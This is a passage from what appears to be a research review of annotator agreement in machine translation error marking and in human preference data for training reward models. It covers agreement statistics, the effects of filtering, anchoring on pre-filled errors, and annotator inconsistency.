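The broadest recent evidence comes from Almaghout and colleagues at Apple, who analysed three sets of human annotations, most of them on passages longer than a sentence. The first was WMT's 2023 MQM data for English–German and Chinese–English, with three independent annotations of each segment. The second was Apple's MQM data on web pages in 70 language pairs, with each segment annotated by two people. The third was WMT's 2025 ESA data for 14 language pairs.

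They compared error spans using F1, which is twice the number of matching spans divided by the total number of spans both annotators marked. If one annotator marks four spans, the other marks six, and three of them match, F1 is 2 × 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.6. In the most lenient version, two spans match if they share at least one character. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is not corrected for chance agreement.

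| Agreement between human annotators (F1) | WMT 2023, MQM | 70 language pairs, MQM | WMT 2025, ESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans that overlap at all | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Overlap measured in characters | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Overlapping spans, both marked major | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Overlapping spans, both marked minor | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Segments that both consider free of errors | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

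An F1 of 0.51 means that only about half of the marks in the WMT 2023 data had a counterpart in another professional's annotation. Oversights alone could produce a figure like this. Suppose a passage contains ten real errors, and two annotators each notice a random five and make no false marks. On average they will have 2.5 errors in common, and F1 will be 2 × 2.5 / (5 + 5) = 0.5. The same figure could arise if annotators notice everything but disagree about what counts as an error. More annotators would fill in oversights, whereas clearer guidelines would help with differing standards.

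Agreement was low even for errors that ought to be clear-cut. In the WMT 2023 data, F1 between annotators was 0.37 for mistranslations, 0.36 for omissions, 0.19 for awkward style and 0.14 for spelling. A dictionary can usually settle how a word is spelled, so differences in taste probably don't explain that last score. Annotators may have overlooked many spelling errors or put them in another category.

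Almaghout and colleagues conclude from the WMT data that annotators agree better on major errors than on minor ones. This held for both WMT datasets, but the reverse was true in the 70 language pairs, with agreement of 0.20 on major errors and 0.27 on minor ones. Annotators count as agreeing only if they find the same error and give it the same severity, so these figures don't show which of the two caused the disagreement. Still, minor errors are a growing problem when comparing good systems, because as translations improve, fewer contain major errors and the ranking depends more on minor ones, which annotators often don't all find.

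Annotators disagreed most about which translations were flawless, with an F1 of 0.10 in the WMT 2023 data and 0.18 in Apple's. The English segments in WMT 2023 averaged 144 words, and a careful reader can nearly always find something to improve in a passage that long. Such labels would provide little consistent signal for training a reward model to distinguish a very good answer from a perfect one.

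The scores calculated from these marks were no more reliable. In the WMT 2023 data, alpha was well below the conventional minimum of 0.667. In Apple's data it reached that level in only a few cases, such as Russian–English and Chinese–English. Agreement was lowest for translations between two non-English languages. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, it was close to zero or negative.

Poor work by some annotators may help explain those last two results. The researchers also had four language models annotate the translations, and one of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed much better with one round of human annotation than with the other. They suspect that the round with lower agreement had quality problems. If so, part of the apparent limit of MQM came from poor annotations, which a developer could detect and replace.

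Replacing people with these models would not have solved the problem. On MQM scores, Gemini agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in 25 of the 70 language pairs, and significantly worse in 7. Most of the 25 were pairs without English, where people agreed with each other least. All four models were worse than people at finding the same minor errors as a human annotator. Stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may be smaller now.

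### Does a simpler scheme help?

ESA annotators don't categorize errors, and they choose the final score themselves. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that choosing a score directly probably reduces disagreement, because a single mark can change a calculated score by several points.

Their figures give only weak support for this. Span overlap was slightly lower in the ESA data than in the WMT 2023 MQM data (0.45 against 0.51), and agreement on both severities was also lower. Alpha for ESA scores was below 0.667 in almost every language pair and subject area, and very low for translations into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania with little digital text. The two datasets also covered different languages, texts and annotators, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the simpler scheme.

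ESA annotators agreed far more often on which segments had no errors, with an F1 of 0.47. This may be less impressive than it looks, because two people who mark very little will leave many of the same segments blank whether or not the translations are good.

### When an alpha of 0.9 is misleading

Translation from English into Egyptian Arabic was an exception in the ESA data. Alpha was above 0.90 in every subject area, which would normally count as excellent, but agreement was high because the translation systems often used the wrong variety of Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, and annotators consistently gave these a score of 0, as the guidelines required.

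A made-up example shows why this pushes alpha so high. Suppose two annotators score 100 translations, and both give 0 to the same 60. Each annotator's scores for the other 40 average about 80, with a standard deviation of 15, but the two sets of scores are unrelated. Alpha, calculated with squared differences, is still about 0.94, because the gap between 0 and 80 widens the overall spread of scores so much that their disagreement over the other 40 looks tiny.

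The high alpha reflects real agreement about which translations were in the wrong variety, and a reward based on the annotators' scores would teach a policy to write Egyptian Arabic. But the high alpha is almost no evidence of whether annotators could tell a good Egyptian translation from a mediocre one. Once the policy had learned to use the right variety, its output would no longer include the easy cases, and agreement on the rest might be no better than for other languages. A developer can check for this by recalculating alpha without the translations that scored 0.

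The models made the opposite mistake, giving the Standard Arabic translations high scores because the meaning was accurate, even though their instructions contained the same rule. Alpha between models and people was negative.

### Finding an error and judging its severity

*LQM*, the linguistically detailed version of MQM, reports higher agreement on error spans and separates the steps more clearly. Its annotators, who were linguists and trained native speakers, marked errors in translations between English and several Arabic dialects. *LQM* measures agreement on 377 items that two people annotated.

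| What both annotators had to agree on | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Spans that overlap at all | 0.821 | |
| Exactly the same span | 0.440 | |
| Broad category, where spans overlap | 0.662 | 0.681 |
| Severity, where spans overlap | 0.630 | 0.427 |
| Exact span, detailed error type and severity together | 0.388 | |

These annotators usually noticed the same problems but often drew the boundaries differently, which has no effect on a score that counts errors. Even when two annotators had marked overlapping text, they agreed much less on the severity of the error (kappa 0.427) than on its broad category (0.681).

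This can be a problem for severity-weighted scores, because the annotators agreed fairly well on an error's category, which the *LQM* formula ignores, but less well on its severity, which can multiply the penalty by up to 25. A developer could reduce the effect of this disagreement by using a smaller range of weights or averaging several severity judgments for the same error.

It isn't clear why overlap was so much higher here than in Apple's data. The linguistic categories may have helped. Annotators also used ordinary MQM on translations by the same six systems, but *LQM* gives no agreement figure for comparison. The material probably also made agreement easier. The sentences came from television dialogue and were likely much shorter than the polished passages in Apple's study, and the systems made many conspicuous errors, such as answering in the wrong dialect.

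### Does more time and skill change the picture?

Annotators can agree only on errors they notice, and finding errors takes time. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that standard evaluations are far too quick. They recruited 13 professional translators with relevant degrees, tested and interviewed them, and had them annotate eight English–Russian translations of each segment from WMT's 2024 competition. The translators used a new scheme, RATE, which has ten main error categories, five severity levels, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

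A second group annotated the same translations with ESA. These in-house annotators were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but they didn't need a degree or experience in translation. The researchers compared both groups' annotations with WMT's original ESA annotations.

| | WMT's ESA | In-house ESA | RATE with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per translated segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
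| Errors per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Minor errors | 0.43 | 1.66 | 2.59 |

The experts spent about 11 times as long as WMT's annotators and marked 7 times as many errors. The new scheme can't explain the whole difference, because the annotators and the time they spent also changed. The in-house group used nearly the same method as WMT and still found five times as many errors as WMT's annotators, which accounts for about two thirds of the difference between WMT and the experts. Popov and colleagues conclude that choosing the right annotators may matter more than choosing the right scheme. However, the in-house group's guidelines included extra examples of minor and major errors, so instructions may also have played a part.

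The experts marked almost the same number of major errors per segment as the in-house group, and nearly all the extra errors they marked were minor. A developer who mainly wants to catch serious mistakes might therefore gain little from paying for the most expensive annotators, but one comparing very good translations might gain a lot.

Only one expert annotated each segment, so agreement among the experts can't be measured. The in-house group annotated everything three times, and the errors found by pairs of its annotators overlapped by 59%. Popov and colleagues call this "reasonably good". The figure is similar to the span overlap in the WMT 2023 MQM data, though the two calculations differ in detail.

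The researchers also measured how far the groups' errors overlapped. The experts covered 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, while WMT's annotators covered only 21% of the experts'. The 90% figure is probably inflated. The calculation counts a segment as 100% covered if WMT's annotators marked nothing in it, which must have happened often because they averaged 0.65 errors per segment. People who highlight more text are also more likely to overlap with any given mark. Both problems are smaller in the comparison between the experts and the in-house group, where the experts covered 65% of the in-house group's errors and the in-house group covered 52% of the experts'.

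Some of the experts' extra errors may not have been real, since annotators with plenty of time and instructions to be thorough may start marking matters of taste. RATE has a severity level for debatable flaws, but it accounted for only 0.33 of the 4.66 errors per segment. There is also indirect evidence that the extra marks carried information: all eight translation systems differed significantly on MQM-style scores based on the experts' errors, while WMT's annotations of the same segments sorted them into only four groups. Random marks would have blurred the differences between systems, though a preference that the experts shared could have sharpened them without being correct.

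### Oversights or different standards?

A second pass over the same text offers a way to find out why annotators disagree. *MQM Re-Annotation* describes an experiment in which professional translators received a set of existing error marks and could delete, change or add to them. The marks came from the same translator's earlier work, from another translator, or from an automatic system, and the translators didn't know which. The texts were news articles from WMT's 2023 data. These are the results for Chinese–English, as percentages of the original marks:

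| Source of the original marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same translator | 10.9% | 7.8% | 81.3% | 30.1% |
| Another translator | 25.3% | 12.8% | 61.9% | 59.2% |
| Automatic system | 28.7% | 23.3% | 48.0% | 173.8% |

The first row is the most informative. For every 100 original marks, translators who returned to their own work deleted 11, kept or changed 89, and added 30, so their first pass had caught about 75% of the errors on the final list. For English–German the figure was about 69%. Most people's standards probably don't change much between two readings, so the additions were mainly errors the translators had missed the first time.

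The same calculation for another translator's marks gives 56% in Chinese–English and 59% in English–German. These lower figures and the higher rate of deletions suggest that different standards add to the disagreement. But oversights seem to explain a good part of why two annotators have only about half of their errors in common. That is encouraging for anyone collecting reward data, because a second reader can catch an oversight, but adding readers won't settle a dispute about standards unless someone rules on it.

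*MQM Re-Annotation* tests whether the second pass made the labels more reliable. For each document, one translator revised their own marks, while two others revised each other's. The researchers then compared the first translator's marks with those of the other two. Neither side had seen the other's marks, so copying couldn't explain any agreement between them.

Agreement rose on both of the study's measures after revision. In English–German, character overlap between two annotators' work was 0.324 or 0.348 before revision, depending on the pair of translators, and 0.394 or 0.384 after both sides were revised. The second measure, which is closer to what a reward model needs, is how often two annotators' scores rank a pair of translations the same way, counting shared ties. It rose from about 57% to about 65% in English–German and from about 53% to 57% in Chinese–English.

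A developer who calculates preference labels from one person's MQM marks could expect agreement at those percentages. Even after professionals revised the marks, the labels conflicted in at least a third of the comparisons. Revision doubles the human work, and averaging two independent annotations would probably improve agreement too.

### Pre-filled errors and the risk of anchoring

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, translators revised error marks produced by two language models. This took slightly less time than marking errors from scratch (12% less in Chinese–English and 2% less in English–German), and it brought the translators' marks closer to the revised human annotations in nearly every comparison.

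The ESA version of this idea appears to have a larger effect. Almaghout and colleagues summarise a 2025 experiment by Vilém Zouhar, Tom Kocmi and Mrinmaya Sachan in which annotators who started from AI-generated marks ended with 1.6 error spans per segment, compared with 0.5 without assistance. They were also more consistent with one another. Filtering out segments that seemed to have no errors cut the annotation budget by 24%.

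Higher consistency is hard to interpret here. If two annotators start from the same list of errors and both accept it without much thought, they will agree almost perfectly, but mostly because they are repeating the software's output. Psychologists call this pull towards a starting value anchoring. Filtering adds a related risk, because if the software misses an error and removes the segment, no annotator can mark it.

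*MQM Re-Annotation* tested directly for anchoring. In one document per language pair, the researchers planted false errors among the real marks. Each was one or two randomly chosen words that none of three human annotators had marked, labelled as a major error in a random category. Translators kept 12.8% of these unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German, though attentive translators should have deleted nearly all of them. The rate varied widely between people. The median English–German translator kept 13.5%, while one kept 78.8%.

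Most translators were therefore checking the marks, and a few were mostly approving them. A developer could identify these few by routinely planting false error marks. But random false marks are easy to spot, since the marked words are usually correct. A language model's mistakes are more plausible. It might flag an unusual but correct idiom, and a hesitant annotator might defer to it. The test therefore probably underestimates how often annotators would accept a real model's false alarms.

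There is also evidence against simple anchoring. Translators who received automatic marks deleted or changed more than half of them in both language pairs and added about twice as many errors as the software had found, so they clearly didn't treat the list as complete. The improvement also appeared when the researchers compared the translators' work with annotations made without automatic marks, which would be unlikely if the translators had just copied the software. These results suggest that pre-filled errors can create real agreement when professionals revise them, but that agreement between people who saw the same pre-filled list is poor evidence of real agreement. A fairer test would give annotators lists from different sources or compare them with someone who started without a list.

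### What this suggests about rubrics

Checking a chatbot's answer against a rubric is easier than searching it for errors. With a criterion such as "states that the boiling point falls with altitude", the annotator knows what to look for and doesn't have to choose a span or a category. The annotator doesn't have to judge severity either, because the rubric's author has already set the criterion's weight. This removes several sources of disagreement in MQM.

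The Egyptian Arabic translations are the closest parallel to rubric criteria in the translation data. Annotators answered a yes-or-no question about the language variety, with a fixed penalty for the wrong answer, and agreed almost perfectly. Many rubric criteria are less clear-cut. A criterion such as "explains the reason clearly" leaves as much to personal judgment as "awkward style", on which professional translators had an F1 of 0.19.

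A rubric also resembles a list of errors written in advance. Two experts who write rubrics for the same prompt may choose different criteria or weight them differently, just as two translators notice different errors. If all the annotators use one expert's rubric, their agreement can be high even when experts disagree about the criteria or weights. To measure that disagreement, several experts would have to write rubrics independently and score the same answers with each one.

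## How well do annotators agree when they choose the better response?

Choosing the better of two responses is simpler than marking errors, because the annotator doesn't have to find spans, pick categories or judge severities. But two people who guess will agree half the time, so the raw agreement rate overstates how consistent annotators' judgments are. Kappa corrects for chance agreement. If the first and second responses win about equally often, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so 75% agreement means a kappa of 0.5. The two positions usually do win at similar rates, so preference data rarely have the lopsided labels that make percent agreement so misleading in error annotation.

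### The first preference datasets

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), labellers hired to compare summaries made the same choice as the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, labellers ranked several responses to each prompt and could declare ties. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports agreement of about 73% among the labellers who produced the training data and 77% in a separate group.

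Anthropic's early helpfulness data came from crowdworkers who chose between two responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the crowdworkers and the company's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

All of these figures include agreement by chance. If annotators chose each of two answers equally often, with no ties, 73% agreement would be a kappa of 0.46, and 63% would be 0.26.

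### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Better-qualified annotators still disagree often. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long AI-written research reports. Each recruit first had to match the researchers' answers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. Three experts then judged each of 5,651 pairs, with the reports side by side and no option to call a tie. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.428. Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.503) and lowest for the arts (0.348). The researchers had deliberately made the choices hard by removing weak reports and keeping the best two for each question.

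Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels, and their best model reached 65.68%. But they test the model against the majority vote of three experts, which is usually more reliable than one expert's choice. If every pair had a better report and each expert identified it 83% of the time, the experts would agree with each other about 71% of the time, but a model that always identified the better report would match the majority vote 92% of the time. The limit is as low as 71.4% only if the experts are certain about some pairs and choose at random for the rest. The model may therefore have more room to improve than the comparison suggests.

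*PanicToCalm* (2025), which develops a counselling chatbot for panic attacks, reports a much smaller comparison. Three experts selected the more appropriate response in each of 50 pairs. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, another coefficient that corrects for chance, was 0.415 (95% confidence interval 0.208 to 0.622).

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people relabel pairs that human annotators had already checked. The new labels matched the old ones on 81% of pairs with a fairly objective answer and 76% of subjective ones. Some mismatches may have arisen because the original annotators could consult language models and the relabellers couldn't. The original annotators had also discarded pairs they couldn't decide, which probably raised agreement.

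Agreement was lower in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses. Four annotators judged each pair, and they could call a tie or say whether their preference was slight or significant. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.268. Like alpha with squared differences, this kappa gives far more weight to a disagreement between opposite significant preferences than to one between opposite slight preferences.

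| Source | Annotators | Ties allowed? | Agreement | Chance removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | 3 experts per pair | No | 71.4% | No |
| Lv and colleagues | Same experts | No | Kappa 0.428 | Yes |
| *PanicToCalm* | 3 experts | Asked to pick one | AC2 0.415 | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | People relabelling checked pairs | Undecidable pairs discarded | 81% objective, 76% subjective | No |
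| Zhang and colleagues, on MultiPref | 4 per pair | Yes | Weighted kappa 0.268 | Yes |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 3 to 5 per pair, from a pool of over 6,400 | No | Weighted kappa 0.890, after filtering | Yes |

The last figure is so high mainly because of how NVIDIA, which published the dataset, filtered the labels. The other figures suggest moderate agreement at best.

The rule on ties affects these figures because some annotators call ties more often than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments of visual appeal, one annotator never called a tie and another did so in 25.7% of comparisons. Annotators who called more ties tended to agree less with the group. Forcing a choice removes this variation, but annotators who see no difference between two responses then have to pick a winner almost at random.

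Developers can't calculate agreement if only one person judged each pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used four preference datasets, but most comparisons in one of them had a single label, so only the small subset with at least two labels was usable.

### How NVIDIA collected and filtered HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2, also from NVIDIA, contains about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. NVIDIA first released ratings of the responses, then preferences between them. Both releases include figures for annotator agreement before and after filtering.

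For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators in the United States scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so that the scores would reflect any large difference in quality. At least three annotators rated each response, and two more were added if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The average was 3.41 annotators per response, which implies that about a fifth of the responses needed the extra two.

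Wang and colleagues report quadratically weighted kappa at three stages:

| Attribute | Initial collection | After improvements | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Clearer guidelines probably explain part of the first rise in agreement on helpfulness, from 0.465 to 0.706. NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, settled unclear cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is ambiguous. But they also kept only the three ratings that agreed most, reviewed every annotation at least twice, and removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others. The published figures don't separate the effect of better instructions from that of removing disagreement.

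In the final step, NVIDIA and Scale AI dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. Over the whole process, they excluded about half of all annotations.

Coherence still had a kappa of only 0.428. Nearly every response was coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so annotators had few real differences to agree on.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators per pair rated both responses, then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. The researchers recorded these answers as −1, −2 or −3 if the first response was better and 1, 2 or 3 if the second was. Annotators couldn't call a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for small differences, but they could say that neither response was valid.

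The weighted kappa of the raw preferences was 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar answers for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs in which those three still differed by more than two points. For example, if four annotators answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three answers would be −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so the researchers would remove the pair. These steps raised kappa to 0.843.

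Finally, the researchers averaged the three answers and removed pairs whose average rounded to zero, as it does for −1, −1 and 1. These near-ties made up 22% of the samples, and removing them raised kappa to 0.878.

### Why agreement after filtering doesn't describe the task

Filtering out responses on which annotators disagree raises measured agreement even if the labels are random. Suppose three annotators ignore the responses and choose at random from the same six options, from −3 to 3 without 0. Of the 216 equally likely combinations of answers, 60 span two points or less. Keeping only those 60 produces a weighted kappa, based on squared differences between scores, of about 0.83. Removing the near-ties as well raises it to about 0.86. These values are close to the 0.843 and 0.878 reported for real annotators.

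Keeping the three closest answers out of five has a similar effect. If five people each toss a coin to choose between A and B, at least three will always match, so the three retained answers will agree perfectly.

NVIDIA's annotators were clearly not guessing. The spread filter removed 10% of their pairs, whereas it would remove 72% of the random pairs in the example. The raw kappa is also evidence that they weren't guessing, but the kappa after filtering is not, because it would be high even if they had been.

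Filtering may still help training, because contradictory labels can obscure what annotators agree on. However, it leaves the reward model without labels for many close or contested cases. A policy will still produce responses like these, and the reward model will have to score them by extrapolating from easier ones.

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those for samples that NVIDIA had dropped. They calculated each annotator's preference by subtracting one response's helpfulness score from the other's, and found a weighted kappa of 0.389. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.791 for filtered ratings, because the difference between two scores contains the errors in both. Still, 0.389 and the initial figures of 0.465 and 0.489 are better estimates of agreement on this task than any figure calculated after filtering, and fairer to compare with MQM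 studies that kept every annotation.

### Do people agree with themselves?

Two annotators may disagree because they want different things, or because one or both would answer differently on another day. Asking the same person twice helps tell these apart.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), an October study of chatbots that remember their users, tested whether participants would make the same choices twice. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair drew on personal information about the participant and the other didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

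| Original preference | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Strong | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The participants judged answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what somebody else would want. They still failed to repeat about a third of their choices. Random answers would have matched less than half the time, because the scale included "about the same" and switching to that answer counted as inconsistent.

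Ten people are too few to establish the size of the gap in agreement between slight and strong preferences. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 41% to 75% for slight preferences and 60% to 84% for strong ones. The uncertainty is probably greater, because each participant contributed several comparisons. The researchers nevertheless used only strong preferences for their reward model, keeping 291 of the 673 judgments in which a participant preferred one response.

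With a repeat rate of 68%, two people with identical tastes and the same amount of random inconsistency would also agree with each other only 68% of the time. That is close to the 71.4% agreement among the experts who compared research reports. Those experts had to read both reports in full and were probably more consistent than the participants in the memory study, but their agreement rate alone doesn't show whether they were.

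The problem extends beyond preferences. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which annotators were inconsistent with themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

### Why annotators prefer different responses

Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as divisive if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs where everyone had only a slight preference or none. Divisive pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They read 100 divisive pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled the causes in 50 more pairs from each dataset, and could give a pair more than one.

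| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows different interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
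| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual mistakes and other errors | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response goes through the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Two annotators can disagree here without either making a mistake, because someone who wants advice might prefer the first response and someone who wants a quick reply might prefer the second.

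Errors account for a minority of the disagreements in the table, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most come from individual preferences rather than annotation mistakes. The evidence only partly supports this, because the researchers inferred the causes by comparing responses and didn't ask the annotators to explain their choices or judge the pairs again. If one response is much longer, two people may have different tastes in length, but one person could also be undecided about length and choose differently on different days. The table shows possible sources of disagreement but can't separate stable tastes from indecision.

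Labelling the causes also requires judgment. When the researchers independently labelled the same pairs, kappa for the full set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) add the possibility that an annotator has no preference but has to answer anyway. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. The evidence comes from ratings of chatbot conversations and harmful prompts, not from pairwise choices. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Of 44 cases in which a person had scored an identical response at least 15 points apart, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. These shares apply only to the inconsistent cases, not to all ratings.

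In the data on harmful prompts, annotators who were less consistent also rated harm about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, so averaging more labels may not cancel out their errors. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

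Annotators can also disagree because they interpret the question differently, even if each is perfectly consistent. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive or easy to act on. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal this, because each person would give the same answer again. Clearer instructions could fix this problem, but they can't settle a real difference in taste. Marking each quality separately would at least show where the annotators differ.

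To separate inconsistency from real differences between annotators, a developer needs several people to judge each pair and some of them to judge it twice. If people repeat their own choices 90% of the time but agree with others only 70% of the time, they probably want different things or interpret the question differently. If both figures are about 70%, inconsistency alone could explain the disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

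### What a Bradley-Terry model learns from a split vote

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose response A and 40 choose response B. Everybody might slightly prefer A but often choose carelessly, or 60 people might firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B. A Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote gives A the same advantage in both cases, a reward gap of about 0.41. A policy that learns to produce A gives everybody the response they prefer in the first case, but gives 40% of people the response they like less in the second.

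Developers often replace the individual votes with the majority choice before training, which loses even more information. A 60–40 split and a unanimous vote both become "A is better", and in either case the loss falls as the model widens the gap between the two responses' scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on majority choices and on all individual votes. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the model trained on majority choices gave its favoured response an average 79% chance of winning. The average was still 66% when most annotators had called a tie. Training on all votes made the model less confident, lowering these figures to 67% and 58%. But with either kind of training, the reward gaps were about as large for pairs that divided annotators as for pairs they agreed on.

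The researchers then checked whether a small reward gap could identify divisive pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divisive pair has a smaller reward gap than a randomly chosen pair that annotators agreed on. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. One likely reason is that the responses in a divisive pair often differ in obvious ways, such as length, so a model that has learned the majority's preferences will score one well above the other.

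A model that predicted an average and a spread of rewards for each response, rather than a single reward, did somewhat better at detecting disagreement. It could represent a response that some people love and others dislike. AUROC rose to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, which is still weak, while accuracy at predicting individual preferences stayed about the same. The spread also doesn't distinguish differences in taste from inconsistent annotation, because the training data don't contain that information.

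## What happens to agreement when the same outputs are annotated both ways?

Most agreement figures for error marking and for preferences come from different people judging different texts, so a gap between the two sets of figures could have many causes. A cleaner test has the same people annotate the same outputs in more than one format. Song and colleagues' translation study is the fullest such test, and two studies from 2026 vary the format in a similar way.

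### One set of translations, three formats

Song and colleagues used news translations from WMT's 2023 competition, with 377 Chinese–English segments averaging 32 words and 104 English–German segments averaging 72. To make the comparisons hard, they chose five pairs of translation systems for each language direction that an automatic metric had rated as similar in quality. Eight professional translators worked on Chinese–English and ten on English–German. Each translation kept the same three annotators across all formats.

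To compare the formats, the researchers reduced each annotator's work on a pair to one of three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. For the two MQM formats, they derived these labels from the penalties. They then calculated alpha on the labels.

| Alpha | Pointwise MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Side-by-side choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

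All six values are low, and all except side-by-side MQM in English–German lie within 0.04 of each other. Song and colleagues present higher agreement as a main finding, but they say in their discussion of limitations that the side-by-side formats didn't significantly increase agreement among expert annotators.

Another problem is that the pointwise labels date from 2023, when Google collected them for a different purpose, and the side-by-side labels date from 2024. By then the translators had more experience and had already seen these translations, and either could have raised their agreement.

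The researchers also excluded one Chinese–English annotator, who had marked roughly 6,900 errors in side-by-side MQM, compared with an average of 2,642 across all eight annotators. They dropped every segment this person had worked on, which left 220 of the 377. The exclusion may be reasonable, but it was based on the annotator's behaviour in one of the three formats, so it could have made that format look better.

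### Comparing or itemising?

The three formats cover three of the four designs in the two-by-two grid, so subtracting one format's alpha from another's gives a rough estimate of each factor's effect.

| Change in format | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators mark errors in both formats, but now see two translations together | +0.033 | +0.125 |
| Annotators see two translations in both formats, but now also mark errors | +0.013 | +0.119 |
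| From pointwise MQM to side-by-side choice | +0.020 | +0.006 |

In English–German, seeing both translations and marking errors are each associated with a gain of about 0.12 in agreement. Moving from pointwise MQM to a side-by-side choice adds the comparison but drops the error marking, and the two effects almost cancel out. Testing only those two formats would therefore suggest that the format makes no difference. In Chinese–English, neither factor has much effect on agreement.

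The missing condition is a pointwise rating without error marking, which Freitag and colleagues' earlier experiment included. Professionals who marked errors in that experiment agreed far more than those who gave a rating from 0 to 6, though the two groups were different people. So there is some evidence that marking errors improves agreement whether annotators see one translation or two. The Chinese–English results are hard to reconcile with this, because the gain from marking errors was large in Freitag and colleagues' data and almost zero in Song and colleagues'.

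Song and colleagues suggest that annotators who only choose a preferred output have to weigh accuracy against style in their heads, which gets harder as the text gets longer. To test this, they divided the segments into thirds by length.

| Alpha | Pointwise MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Side-by-side choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, shortest third (about 13 words) | 0.218 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
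| Chinese–English, longest third (about 53 words) | 0.202 | 0.171 | 0.208 |
| English–German, shortest third (about 11 words) | 0.193 | 0.361 | 0.314 |
| English–German, longest third (about 129 words) | 0.231 | 0.285 | 0.165 |

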